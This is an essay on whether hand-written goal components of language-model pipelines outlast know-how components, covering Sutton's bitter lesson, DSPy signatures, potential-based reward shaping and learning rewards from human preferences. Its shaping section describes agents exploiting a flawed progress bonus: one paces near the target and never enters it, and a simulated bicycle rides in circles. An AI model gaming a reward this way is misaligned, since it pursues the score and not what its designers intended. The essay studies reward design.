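# Do goal-stating parts of a language model pipeline outlast the parts that supply know-how?

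## What does the hypothesis say, and what would count against it?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to write text from a very large body of existing text. It stores what it learns in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. People design other parts of the system by hand, such as rules for choosing the training text, example answers, scoring rules, instructions to the finished model, and software that lets the model use tools. Any such hand-designed part is a pipeline component. A goal component states what outcome or conduct the developer wants. A know-how component tells the system how to reach an outcome that something else has already set. One hypothesis is that know-how components fall out of use as models and computing power grow, while goal components remain in use.

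### Where hand design enters

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes six stages of development: data collection and curation, pre-training, post-training, integration into a usable system, release, and later monitoring. Most developers publish little about what they do at each stage. With *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data, code and intermediate versions of a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, so outsiders can see the decisions they made by hand.

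In pretraining, the Olmo 3 models learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text. The team had already removed duplicate documents, decided how much of each kind of source to include, and made higher-quality text appear more often. A shorter run of 100 billion tokens then focused on mathematics, code and question answering, and the team deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning. A further run trained the models on long documents.

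Post-training turns the resulting base model into one that answers requests. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In direct preference optimization, it learns from pairs of answers, one better and one worse. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and is trained to raise the score a reward function gives them. For a mathematics problem, the reward function can be a program that checks the result. Post-training took only nine of the roughly 56 days needed to build the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on a cluster of 1,024 processors.

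More components surround the model once people use it. A prompt is the text the model receives with a request, and the system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions. An agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a file store. Its scaffolding, also called a harness, is the code and instructions that divide its work, manage its memory and call its tools.

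A developer's instruction that a coding agent's program must pass a certain set of tests is a goal component. An instruction to draft a plan, list the files to change, and then edit them one at a time is know-how. Many prompts are mixed components that contain both, and their parts need to be classified separately.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

The expectation that the know-how parts will disappear comes from Rich Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a domain. He reasoned that the cost of computation falls exponentially, but researchers work as if the amount available to them were constant, which makes building in their own knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system. Soon after a typical project ends, far more computation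 is available, but by then the built-in knowledge has complicated the method and made it harder to scale.

Sutton describes a historical pattern in which researchers build knowledge into their systems. This helps in the short term, and they find it satisfying. In the long run, the gains level off and the built-in knowledge even holds progress back. A breakthrough then comes from an opposing approach that scales up search or learning.

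His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In 1997, Deep Blue, IBM's search-based chess machine, outperformed programs built around the structure of the game, and the same thing happened in Go about twenty years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models beat systems that encoded facts about words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Early computer vision methods searched for edges and generalized cylinders, but deep networks use almost none of these ideas.

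Sutton simplifies the chess story. In notes on his essay, Michael Nielsen points out that Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second but evaluated them using roughly 8,000 features, many of which drew on expert chess knowledge. One feature, which mattered in the second game of the 1997 match, concerned the value of a rook behind a pawn that could capture another pawn. Nielsen calls Deep Blue a hybrid. DeepMind's AlphaZero, two decades later, was a purer example of Sutton's point because it started with only the rules and learned by playing.

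Thousands of hand-written features disappeared between Deep Blue and AlphaZero, while the definition of checkmate stayed the same. This illustrates the hypothesis, though nobody was trying to replace checkmate. Breunig (2025), in *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, observes that all of Sutton's fields had objectives that are easy to quantify: a win at Go is unambiguous, and a written transcript shows whether a speech recognizer got the words right. By contrast, most organizations Breunig has encountered have great trouble defining their objectives at all. Sutton's history is therefore evidence about what happens to know-how while the goal stays fixed, but it doesn't test whether the parts that state goals last.

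Sutton also doesn't discuss who supplies the objective. He advises researchers to "build in only the meta-methods", the general procedures by which a system makes its own discoveries. In a 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, Dwarkesh Patel asked him what the reward function of a general learning agent would be. Sutton called it arbitrary, giving the examples of winning for a chess player and perhaps nuts for a squirrel. He also insisted that without a goal a learner has no sense of better or worse. On that view, learning can't start without an objective, but the objective could come from a person, another model or evolution. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) draw the broader lesson from the history of machine learning that learned solutions eventually replace hand-designed ones, and they state no exception for goals.

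It is also unclear how well the bitter lesson fits language models. In a 2026 conversation, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton called them both a positive and a negative example, because they made enormous scaling possible but depend on a finite stock of human text. ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* expands on the second point, arguing that scaling has made models more dependent on handcrafted knowledge, which now enters as training data. If a step-by-step instruction vanishes from a prompt because the developer paid experts to write thousands of worked examples for post-training, that shouldn't count as know-how disappearing, since people still supply it in another part of the pipeline.

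### The claim, and an engineering cousin of it

The version of the hypothesis worth testing is that, as models and compute grow, hand-designed know-how components lose their role sooner and more often than hand-designed goal components in comparable pipelines. A single counterexample would refute an absolute version, in which all know-how components eventually disappear and no goal component ever does. Both versions concern a component's role, so a company that rewrites one of its principles doesn't count against either, because a hand-written principle still does the same job.

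Raykar (2025), a programmer, comes close to this position in *Artisanal shims for the bitter lesson age*. He advises giving the model an objective and some tools, letting it act and respond to feedback, and leaving the method to it. Omar Khattab (2025), who created DSPy, an open-source framework for writing programs that call language models, presents a more detailed view in *On Engineering AI Systems that Endure The Bitter Lesson*. He accepts that search and learning are the right way to build intelligence, but says that whoever builds an application must still decide what the search is for.

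Khattab criticizes prompts by comparing them to an old routine that computes a square root by shifting bits in a way that suits one machine. A reader cannot easily tell what the code is for, and on a different machine it may be wrong or slow. A long prompt similarly mixes the definition of the task with phrases that happened to work on one model, a solving strategy such as "reason step by step", and formatting instructions. When the model changes, it is hard to tell which lines to keep.

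He would write the task down in three forms instead. Natural language covers what people can only express in words. Evaluations, which are tests with criteria for a good result, cover what the engineer would otherwise try to achieve by repeatedly adjusting the prompt. Code covers tools, structure and the flow of information, including where private data must not go. The engineer should be able to replace the model, the inference strategy (how the model works through a problem when it runs) and the learning algorithm without changing any of the three.

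In DSPy, the task definition is called a signature. According to DSPy's *Signatures*, a signature lets the programmer tell the model what it needs to do without specifying how to ask. A signature for answering questions from a document might have two inputs named context and question, an output named answer, and a one-sentence instruction to use only the supplied context. The programmer can give the same signature to a module that answers at once, one that reasons first, or one that acts as an agent.

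So far this looks like the hypothesis, but Khattab also counts "essential control flow and tools" among the safest investments. Control flow is the order in which steps run and the conditions that trigger them, and much of it is know-how. His reason is that neural networks are poor at composing functions reliably, whereas ordinary code does it by construction.

Rivest and Miller (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Separating the Task from the Model*, give an example on which the two views differ. Rivest's program reads farm invoices and extracts the tax. If the quick attempt finds no tax, the program runs the extraction again with explicit reasoning. If the amount is negative, it stops and calls for a person. Rivest wants both rules to stand "even if I have AGI", that is, even with a model of general human-level ability. Under the hypothesis, only the stop on negative amounts should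 last. It is plausibly a goal component, since it limits which results are acceptable. The second attempt is a procedure for getting the right number, and a model that read every invoice correctly the first time would make it unnecessary.

Khattab separates what is specific to the application from what is specific to today's models, whereas the hypothesis separates ends from means. A firm's own sequence of steps for handling an invoice should last on his view but disappear under the hypothesis, so components of that kind can help test the two views against each other. His evidence is that two of his own projects, DSPy and the document search system ColBERT, kept their core abstractions through several generations of models. This is weak evidence because he chose the examples himself from projects that had lasted, and he says his bets could turn out wrong.

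### Three forms of displacement

Displacement is the loss of a component's hand-designed role, and that can happen in three ways.

The simplest case is removal, where a developer deletes the component and doesn't replace it because the model manages without it. Raykar reports that the system prompt of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, shrank from about 300 lines to about 100 when the GPT-5 Codex model arrived. *Agent Harness Design*, from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes moving the decision about how to combine tool calls from the harness to the model.

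In replacement, the slot remains and a trained part fills it, as when a trained network took over judging chess positions. Goal components can be replaced too. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect people's judgements of answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model then supplies the score, where a hand-written rule could have done so. A hand-written goal component can also replace a learned one. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), describing the recipe behind earlier Olmo models, explains that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the learned reward model with a deterministic, rule-based checker.

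In the remaining form, the component stays in the pipeline as readable text, but a model writes it. DSPy's *Signatures in depth* describes a case that is awkward for the hypothesis. DSPy's optimizers, programs that search for better-performing instructions, rewrite the passage of the signature that states the task. They leave the field names and descriptions alone; other code refers to the names and would break if they changed. So the programmer hands over the prose statement of what the program should do, which looks like the goal component.

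The programmer still chooses the metric by which the optimizer scores its drafts, so one could say that the goal is now stated in the metric. Miller proposes that models create these evaluations too, from users' comments and records of their behaviour, though he calls this an open research question.

Whether "goals persist" is true of a pipeline depends on what counts as displacement. For example, a model might draft a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for scoring answers, and a person might glance over it. If displacement means removal, this goal component has lasted. It has also lasted if displacement means replacement, since the criteria are still a document and no trained scorer has absorbed them. But if displacement means people losing the role of writing the criteria, it has largely happened.

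### What would count against it

The plainest evidence against the hypothesis would be a know-how component that survives several generations of much stronger models and whose removal still makes results worse. The removal test is necessary because teams keep old code out of habit. Raykar himself names some candidates that he doesn't expect current training methods to make unnecessary: tricks for compressing an agent's working memory, retries after a failure, and good interface design.

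Breunig's candidate is the chess program Stockfish, which has led the field since 2020 with a small network inside a conventional, hand-engineered search program. This example partly supports the hypothesis and partly counts against it.

A trained network replaced Stockfish's hand-written evaluation of positions, as the hypothesis predicts. Stockfish still relies on search, but this doesn't count against the hypothesis because search is one of Sutton's two general methods. The human engineering that makes the search efficient also survived, contrary to the prediction.

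Know-how that keeps changing form is harder to score. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that prompt engineering and harness design had lifted Claude well above its baseline on building web interfaces and whole applications, but that both then hit ceilings. That matches the middle of Sutton's pattern. But the engineer then designed a new structure of several cooperating agents. If each obsolete workflow is replaced by another hand-designed one, the role persists even though each workflow is short-lived. If a rewritten principle counts as a goal component that survived, a rewritten workflow must also count as know-how that survived, because scoring them differently would bias the result toward the hypothesis.

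The other half of the hypothesis, that goal components last, would be weakened if training absorbed them. We would see this if developers dropped their written criteria, let a model infer what people want from how they behave or react, and got results those people liked at least as much. Khattab bets that models will not soon be able to read specifications from people's minds. Under the takeover form of the hypothesis, widespread use of evaluations that models write and no person checks would also count against it.

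The deletion of 200 lines from the Codex prompt supports the hypothesis only if know-how made up a larger share of the deleted text than of the original prompt. If goals and know-how had shrunk in the same proportion, the claim that goals outlast know-how would have failed in this case.

The hypothesis also needs a deadline. Nielsen objects that Sutton's "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred, and guesses that AlphaZero's approach, tried in 1997, would have lost badly to Deep Blue. A defender of the hypothesis can always reply that a surviving piece of know-how will disappear once there is enough compute. This is sometimes correct, but if defenders use this reply every time, the hypothesis predicts nothing. New models arrive every few weeks or months, so know-how that survives a few years of rapid growth is already some evidence against the hypothesis.

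Each component has to be labelled as a goal or as know-how before anyone knows whether it will survive. The worst mistake would be to label components afterwards, because a defender of the hypothesis could then fit the labels to the outcome. Suppose Rivest's second attempt with reasoning is still running in ten years. A defender could redescribe it as a requirement that doubtful invoices get a second look, and call it a goal. If it had disappeared, the same person would have called it know-how. Many instructions can be read either way. For example, "check your sources before answering" could be a method for being accurate or conduct that the developer values for its own sake. A component that its developers introduced as a means to something else counts as know-how, and it keeps that label however long it lasts.

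## How can one tell whether a component states a goal or supplies know-how?

Labels that people assign in advance are useful only if two readers of the same prompt would mostly agree on them. A substitution test comes fairly close to producing that agreement. The reader imagines replacing the model with a far more capable one and judges whether the system would still need the component to serve the same purpose. The component supplies know-how if the new model could work out the content for itself, and states a goal if the model couldn't because the content records a choice that the developer could have made differently.

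### Four lines of a prompt

Suppose an online shop runs a language model that answers customers, looks up their orders and issues refunds. Its system prompt has four lines:

1. A conversation succeeds if it solves the customer's problem and the customer doesn't write about it again within seven days.
2. To find an order, search by order number, then by email address, then by surname and postcode.
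3. Never refund more than £200 without a manager's approval.
4. Write in a warm, informal tone.

If the purpose remains dealing with customers' problems on the shop's behalf, a far more capable model would still need the success criterion in line 1. Another shop could reasonably count a conversation as a success when the customer leaves five stars, or when the conversation ends within three minutes. A model couldn't infer the shop's choice from skill at answering customers, so line 1 is a goal component.

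The search procedure is know-how, because a better model with access to the order database would find the order without it, possibly by a route nobody had written down. But perhaps the shop put the surname search last because it brings up other customers' addresses. In that case, part of the line protects privacy, and the better model would still need that part. The developer can split the line into a requirement (don't open other customers' records) and a procedure for finding the order.

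Whether the refund limit states a goal or supplies know-how depends on why the shop wrote it. If the shop added it because last year's model was easy to trick into paying out, it supplies know-how that a model with good judgement wouldn't need. If the shop wants a manager to decide on any large payment, the limit states a goal, and being better at judging refunds wouldn't give the model that authority. Probably both reasons played a part, which makes the limit a mixed component. The £200 figure itself may be a guess at the payment size above which a mistake would cost more than a manager's time, and a better system could improve on that guess.

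The tone line works the same way. It states a preference if the shop simply likes to sound friendly, but it records a method if the shop adopted the tone because a trial found fewer complaints with it. In the second case, a better model might drop the friendly tone for a customer who is clearly in a hurry.

Whether a line states a goal or supplies know-how often depends on the developer's reason for including it rather than on its wording. A design note or code comment sometimes records that reason. If there is no record and both readings are plausible, "undecided" is a better label than a guess.

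The test as stated misclassifies some facts. A fifth line might read, "The returns warehouse is at 14 Mill Lane." No model could deduce the address, however capable, so the test would wrongly classify the line as a goal. The fix is to give the imagined system the same access to the shop's records as the person who wrote the prompt, but not that person's right to decide what the shop wants. It could then look up the address, and the test would classify the line as know-how.

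The hypothesis could still turn out to be false under this test. The test labels as know-how whatever an imagined system with unlimited skill could do without, while the hypothesis is about what developers do with the models they actually get over the next few years. The shop might keep its search procedure because three fixed steps cost less than having a model work out the search, or because models stay bad at using this particular database. It might also let a model draft the success criterion. Either outcome would count against the hypothesis, though the search procedure would still be labeled know-how and the success criterion a goal.

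### Rewards that speed up learning and leave the goal alone

Reinforcement learning has an exact version of the test. The standard setting is a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between states by taking actions, and the next state may depend partly on chance. Each move earns a reward R. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ to the power t, where γ is a discount between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy maximizes the expected total discounted reward.

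A learner that is rewarded only for reaching a distant target gets no feedback until it reaches the target by chance. Designers therefore often supplement this reward, R, with an extra reward, F, for signs of progress, a practice called shaping. R defines the goal. For the substitution test, the far more capable system is a learner that always finds an optimal policy. If that learner behaves the same with R + F as with R alone, F supplies only know-how.

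Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards have this property. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which can be any rough score of how promising the state is. For a move from s to s′, set

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Adding this F leaves the optimal policies exactly as they were. To see why, add up the discounted shaping rewards along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

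[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) after n steps.

The sum telescopes because the positive term in each bracket cancels the negative term in the next. As n grows, γⁿ goes to zero, leaving only −Φ(s₀). (If the run ends, the final state must have a potential of zero.) The agent doesn't choose where it starts, so shaping shifts the total for every policy by the same amount and cannot change which policy is best. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the theorem, notes that nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal for the same reason.

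A more obvious way to encourage progress is to give the agent a bonus for every step toward the target, with no penalty for retreating. Suppose the agent starts ten steps away and receives 1 for arriving, which ends the run, with a bonus of 0.1 per step forward and a discount of 0.99. If it steps forward and back forever, it receives 0.1 on every other step, for a discounted total of 0.1 / (1 − 0.99²), or about 5.03. The potential-based alternative sets Φ at −0.1 for each step of distance, so the potential is −1 at the start and 0 at the target. Moving from ten steps away to nine then adds 0.109 to the reward, and moving back subtracts 0.09.

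| Behaviour | Arrival reward only | With the 0.1 bonus | With potential-based shaping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walk straight to the target | 0.91 | 1.87 | 1.91 |
| Step forward and back for ever | 0 | 5.03 | 1.00 |
| Walk to the last square, then pace for ever | 0 | 5.41 | 1.00 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

With the bonus, the best plan is to walk to the square beside the target and never enter the target. The designer meant the bonus as a hint about how to reach the target, but it has changed the goal. Potential-based shaping adds 1.00 to every row, so walking straight to the target is still the best plan.

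A larger reward for reaching the goal doesn't reliably solve the problem. In Klassen's example, which has no discounting, each step has a reward of −1 and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. Adding a bonus of 3 for each forward step makes one step forward and one step back worth +1 in total, so enough repetitions add up to more than any finite goal reward. Subtracting 3 for each backward step returns the total for the round trip to −2, which is what it was without the bonus.

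Randløv and Alstrøm made this mistake in their first experiments for *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), in which they trained an agent to balance a bicycle and steer it to a goal. They rewarded the agent for driving toward the goal but didn't punish it for driving away, so it learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

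Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any extra reward that isn't potential-based may make a worse policy optimal. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that potential-based shaping is still the only safe addition even if the guarantee has to cover a much smaller set of environments. More changes are safe when the guarantee only has to cover a single known task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises every change to the reward that preserves a given task's optimal policies. For example, a small penalty for entering a dead end that no good route uses doesn't change which route is best. If someone later opens a shortcut through the dead end, the same penalty could steer the agent away from the best route. Whether an extra reward interferes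 with the goal can therefore depend on the environment as well as on the reward.

### Shaping as a first guess

Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that potential-based shaping has the same effect as choosing the agent's starting beliefs, even though shaping reaches the agent as reward and so looks like part of the objective.

The proof concerns Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table of Q-values, each an estimate of the future reward from taking a particular action in a particular state. After every move, the agent shifts its estimate for that move part of the way toward the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The proof involves two such learners. One starts with an ordinary table and receives shaping rewards. The other receives no shaping rewards, but every entry in its table starts higher by Φ(s),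 the potential of the state.

Suppose both learners make the same move from s to s′. The shaped learner's correction includes γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) through the reward. The other learner's correction includes the same terms, with γΦ(s′) coming from its estimate for the next state and −Φ(s) from subtracting its old estimate. The two corrections are equal, so the gap between the learners' tables stays the same after every update. That gap is the same for all actions in a state, so any learner that chooses by comparing actions, as almost all do, will choose with the same probabilities in both cases.

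Wiewiora concludes that with a finite list of states, one may as well put the potential, Φ, in the starting table of values and leave the reward alone. For continuous states, shaping the reward may still have some advantage. In both cases, Φ is a first guess about how good each state is, which the agent revises as it gains experience. In one of Ng and colleagues' tests, which Klassen describes, the agent crosses a grid where each move succeeds with probability 0.8. Dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8 gives a quick estimate of the number of moves left, and the potential was the negative of that estimate. The ideal potential would be the true value of every state, which would make learning easy because the designer would already have done most of it.

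Wiewiora warns that if the starting values are guessed too low, an agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions just to find the goal once. It would still have the same optimal policy at the end, as one would expect if the know-how is poor but the goal is intact.

### Rewards for limited learners

The guarantee applies to optimal policies, and real agents often run out of time, memory or data long before they find one. The designer may get better results from such an agent by giving it a reward that differs from the real objective.

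*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) separates two functions that work on reinforcement learning usually treats as one: the fitness function, by which the designer scores the agent's whole life, and the reward function, which gives the agent the signal it learns from. The optimal reward function is the one that leads a given agent to the highest average fitness across the environments it may face.

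In one of their experiments, the agent lived on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for every time step on which it wasn't hungry. Drinking didn't add to fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. The team tried 3,240 reward functions. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being only hungry, so it penalised thirst by 0.04. Every reward function that beat the best purely food-based one also penalised thirst. Some reward functions made relief from thirst so rewarding that the agent didn't eat often enough.

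The thirst penalty is know-how relative to the goal of eating, because a good enough learner rewarded only for food would discover that it has to drink. This learner ran for only 75,000 steps, and the penalty saved it time.

A follow-up by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, describes a more extreme case. An agent looked for worms at the ends of three corridors. It couldn't see a worm until it stood on the same square, and it couldn't remember which corridors it had just checked. When rewarded only for eating, it ate about one worm in 10,000 steps, while an agent moving at random ate about 60. With the best reward function the team found, it ate about 409. That function gave far more weight to doing things the agent hadn't done recently (0.989) than to eating (0.147). Potential-based shaping couldn't have achieved this, because its influence fades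 with experience and this agent had to keep exploring all its life.

If rewards contain know-how that makes up for an agent's limits, less of it should be useful as those limits shrink. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) tested this in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* by varying how many moves ahead the agent could plan. They used the same corridors, but the agent could see the worm and never needed to look more than eight moves ahead. At a depth of eight or more, the designer's objective was the best possible reward, and the novelty bonus added nothing. At a depth of zero, the agent acted randomly whatever the reward. At depths in between, a well-chosen reward helped a great deal, sometimes as much as two or more extra moves of planning.

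A reward can usefully contain the most know-how when the agent has middling ability, because a very weak agent can't use the advice. Past that point, the result illustrates on a small scale the hypothesis that goals outlast know-how, because as the agent improves, the best reward comes to match what the designer wanted. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that this convergence holds generally, and call for theory to support it.

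Their other experiments show that the imagined system in the substitution test has to be better in the respect that the component makes up for. The forgetful agent, which couldn't see distant worms, already planned without any depth limit, so more planning would not have replaced its novelty bonus. In their version of that task, it ate 0.075 worms per step with the best reward, while an agent that kept track of which corridors it had searched ate 0.115. Similarly, a prompt line that compensates for a model's poor memory will still be needed if the model only gets better at mathematics.

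The thirst penalty and the novelty bonus also differ from potential-based shaping in that they may change a stronger agent's best policy. A strong novelty bonus, for example, could keep a capable agent touring corridors that it knows are empty. So an extra reward that passes the formal test is know-how, but one that fails isn't necessarily a goal, because the designer may have added it only as a means, with side effects on what the agent ends up pursuing. Upgrading the model includes removing such rewards, which can do harm if left in place.

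### When learned rewards capture "what"

The experiments so far found good rewards by trying thousands of candidates. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) instead trained a neural network to produce the reward. Each agent started from a random policy and learned from the network's rewards over a lifetime of many attempts. The researchers then adjusted the network so that the next agents would collect more of the task's own reward over their lifetimes.

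In one task, each attempt took place in a room with three objects. Object A was worth anything from −1 to 1, B was always bad or worthless, and C was worth between 0 and 0.5. These values stayed fixed during a lifetime but varied between lifetimes. Agents trained with the learned reward tried A and C, then stayed with the better one, and avoided B throughout. In another task, the objects were boxes that opened only after the agent had picked up a key, which was itself worth nothing. Agents trained with the task's own reward never learned to open a box, while those trained with the learned reward explored nearly optimally.

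Zheng and colleagues then changed the agents. They swapped left with right and up with down, or added four diagonal moves. They also trained Q-learning agents with a reward network that had been trained using a different learning algorithm. The learned reward remained useful in all these cases. They compared it with two methods, RL² and MAML, that pass on a trained policy instead of a reward. With the directions swapped, both did poorly because the policies were tied to the old controls. With extra moves or a different algorithm, the old policies couldn't be applied at all. But when nothing changed, RL² did better than the learned reward, since its agents already knew how to get around, while agents trained with the learned reward had to start from scratch.

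The paper's explanation is that rewards capture "what" an agent should strive to do and policies capture "how" it should behave. This distinction differs from the one between goals and know-how used here, so it doesn't directly support the idea that goals outlast know-how. The goal was the task's own reward, which stayed fixed throughout. "Fetch the key" and "try A and C, then choose" are both means to that goal. Under the substitution test they are know-how, because a more capable agent could have discovered them.

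They transferred because the network rewarded changes in the state of the room, regardless of which button the agent had pressed. Only know-how about the room, not the controls, survived a change of controls. So the fact that a component works with many different agents doesn't prove that it states a goal. A prompt line that helps five different models may only describe the shop's database well. The distinction Zheng and colleagues drew is closer to Khattab's division between the application and the model than to a division between ends and means.

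### One agent's goal is another's means

All this assumes that someone can state the purpose before deciding how to achieve it, which software engineers have long doubted. Swartout and Balzer argued in 1982, in *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation*, that developers have to work on the specification and the implementation together instead of finishing the specification first.

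The shop's prompt shows how this might happen. Suppose the model can't verify who is writing to it, so the shop adds a rule that refunds go only to the card used to pay for the order. The rule began as a workaround, but after two years customers expect it, the accounts department depends on it, and the shop would keep it even with a model that could verify anyone. Or suppose the shop discovers that the model writes good Portuguese and adds a requirement to reply in the customer's language, which nobody wanted until it was possible. A developer who fixed the list of goals at the start would have left both rules off it.

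It is also unclear how far up the chain of purposes one should go. The shop cares about repeat messages because annoyed customers leave, and it cares about customers leaving because it wants to make money. If the fixed purpose is profit, then even the seven-day criterion in line 1 is know-how, a theory about what makes shops profitable, and a sufficiently capable system might replace it with a better one. If one goes far enough up the chain, almost every goal component becomes know-how. Singh and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about animals in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. Eating, sex and childhood play all merely predict evolutionary success, some more directly than others, so rewards for play and rewards for food differ only in degree.

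A goal given to one component can also be a step in the larger system's task. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) describes FeUdal Networks, in which a manager network sets goals for a worker network. The worker learns to pursue these goals, while the manager adjusts them to increase the reward from the overall task. Similarly, when one agent sends another to find an order number, finding it is the second agent's goal but only a step in the overall task.

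I don't think these objections defeat the distinction, but they make it relative to a purpose that somebody has to name.

For a language model pipeline, the sensible purpose to use is that of whoever deploys the system, at the level where they make their own decisions. Line 1 is a goal at that level because the shop decides that seven quiet days count as success, rather than leaving the model to work out what would be profitable. If the shop later told the model only to maximise profit, the label would change because the shop had handed that decision to the model.

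### What the labels can bear

Even with the purpose fixed, know-how comes in degrees, depending on how much better a system would have to be before the component made no difference. In the corridor experiment with visible worms, the component stopped mattering at a planning depth of eight. The shop's search procedure may already be unnecessary with a current model. The part of the refund limit that guards against trickery is also know-how, but it could be needed for much longer, because the model would have to resist people trying to fool it.

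A component's type doesn't reliably show whether it states a goal or supplies know-how. A reward function is supposed to define the goal, but a potential-based shaping reward contains only hints. Two filters on training text can run on nearly identical code and still differ in this respect. One that removes badly written pages so that the model learns more supplies know-how, while one that removes pages about pathogens so that the model lacks a dangerous ability serves a goal. A single rubric can contain both kinds of criteria.

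Counting how many prompts, filters or reward functions developers have kept therefore gives little evidence about whether goal-stating parts outlast those that supply know-how. Counting the lines deleted from the Codex prompt also gives little evidence until someone has labelled each line as stating a goal or supplying know-how.

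## Why should know-how be learned away and goals not?

Labelling a prompt's lines makes it possible to check whether goals outlast know-how, but gives no reason to expect that they will. The best reason is that experience can show whether a method works, while experience alone can't show whether a goal is worth having. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. People judge know-how by how well it serves an objective, so a signal for training it exists.
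2. Given such a signal and enough compute, search and learning match or beat what people write by hand.
3. An objective can't be scored by itself, only by some further standard.
4. People supply that standard.

If all of this is true, know-how components should lose their role as compute grows, while people continue to supply the goals. The argument is broadly right about know-how, but only a weak form of it holds for goals, and that form gives goal-stating parts much less protection from being learned away than the hypothesis claims.

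### Can experience replace written know-how?

In chess the signal is very clear. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of methods for inferring preferences from behaviour, gives the reward as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. A program that plays against itself can use this reward to test whether any advice about rooks is worth following. The online shop can test its procedure for finding orders in a similar way. It sends half the enquiries through the written procedure, lets the model choose how to search for the other half, and counts the orders found in each half.

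Sometimes the signal exists but is too rare to be much use. If a refund procedure lets through one serious fraud in every 10,000 conversations, the shop would need about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing even one. A one-sentence warning from an experienced manager is much easier to get.

The signal also depends on someone stating the objective well enough to score it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where it isn't clear how to write a reward function that a robot could compute from its sensors. Until somebody solves that problem, we can't automatically tell good advice about scrambling eggs from bad. Know-how therefore tends to last longer when the goal it serves is vague.

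No theorem guarantees that enough compute will be available. Rawat and Rust describe what the mathematician Richard Bellman called the curse of dimensionality. If a planner divides each continuous quantity in a problem into ten steps, three quantities give 1,000 possible states and ten give 10 billion. For the hardest problems of this kind, the compute that any algorithm needs grows exponentially with the number of quantities. Many real problems have structure that a neural network can exploit, which is probably why learning did so well in the fields Sutton discusses. But the power of search and learning has been observed rather than proven, and know-how about where a problem's structure lies could stay useful for a long time.

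### Learning an objective from people's choices

Choosing an objective requires a standard outside it. Suppose the shop can't decide whether to measure success by quiet weeks or by five-star reviews, so it tries two versions of its assistant. Version A leaves 80% of customers quiet for a week and gets five stars from 60%, while version B leaves 70% quiet and gets five stars from 75%. Which version is better depends on which measure the shop uses. Data from more customers would make the percentages more precise, but it wouldn't settle that choice. The shop could pick the version that makes more money, but then money would be the objective, and someone could ask why money is the right measure.

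People can show what they want by choosing between options, without writing the objective down. Christiano and colleagues built a system that learns from such choices.

The team trained two neural networks. The policy controlled a simulated robot or played an Atari game, and the reward model scored what the policy did. From time to time, a person watched two clips of the policy's behavior, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, called it a tie, or declined to judge. The team fitted the reward model to these choices while training the policy to get higher scores from it.

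Fitting the model requires an assumption about how choices depend on rewards. If the clips have total rewards r₁ and r₂, the team assumed that a person prefers clip 1 with probability

P = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

Totals of 2 and 1, for example, give a probability of 73%. The team assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which lowers the figure to 71%. Training then adjusts the rewards so that the predicted choices match the recorded ones as closely as possible.

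On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the task's real reward function. With 1,400 comparisons, made by a program that knew the real reward, agents did slightly better than those trained on the reward itself. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped, because it gave credit for behaviour that usually led to high reward later. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task with no existing reward function, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. Atari games were harder, and with human feedback the agent never got past the first level of *Qbert*.

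In this work, a trained network replaced the hand-written reward function, which is about as pure a goal component as reinforcement learning has. This refutes the absolute version of the hypothesis, that goal-stating parts are never learned away.

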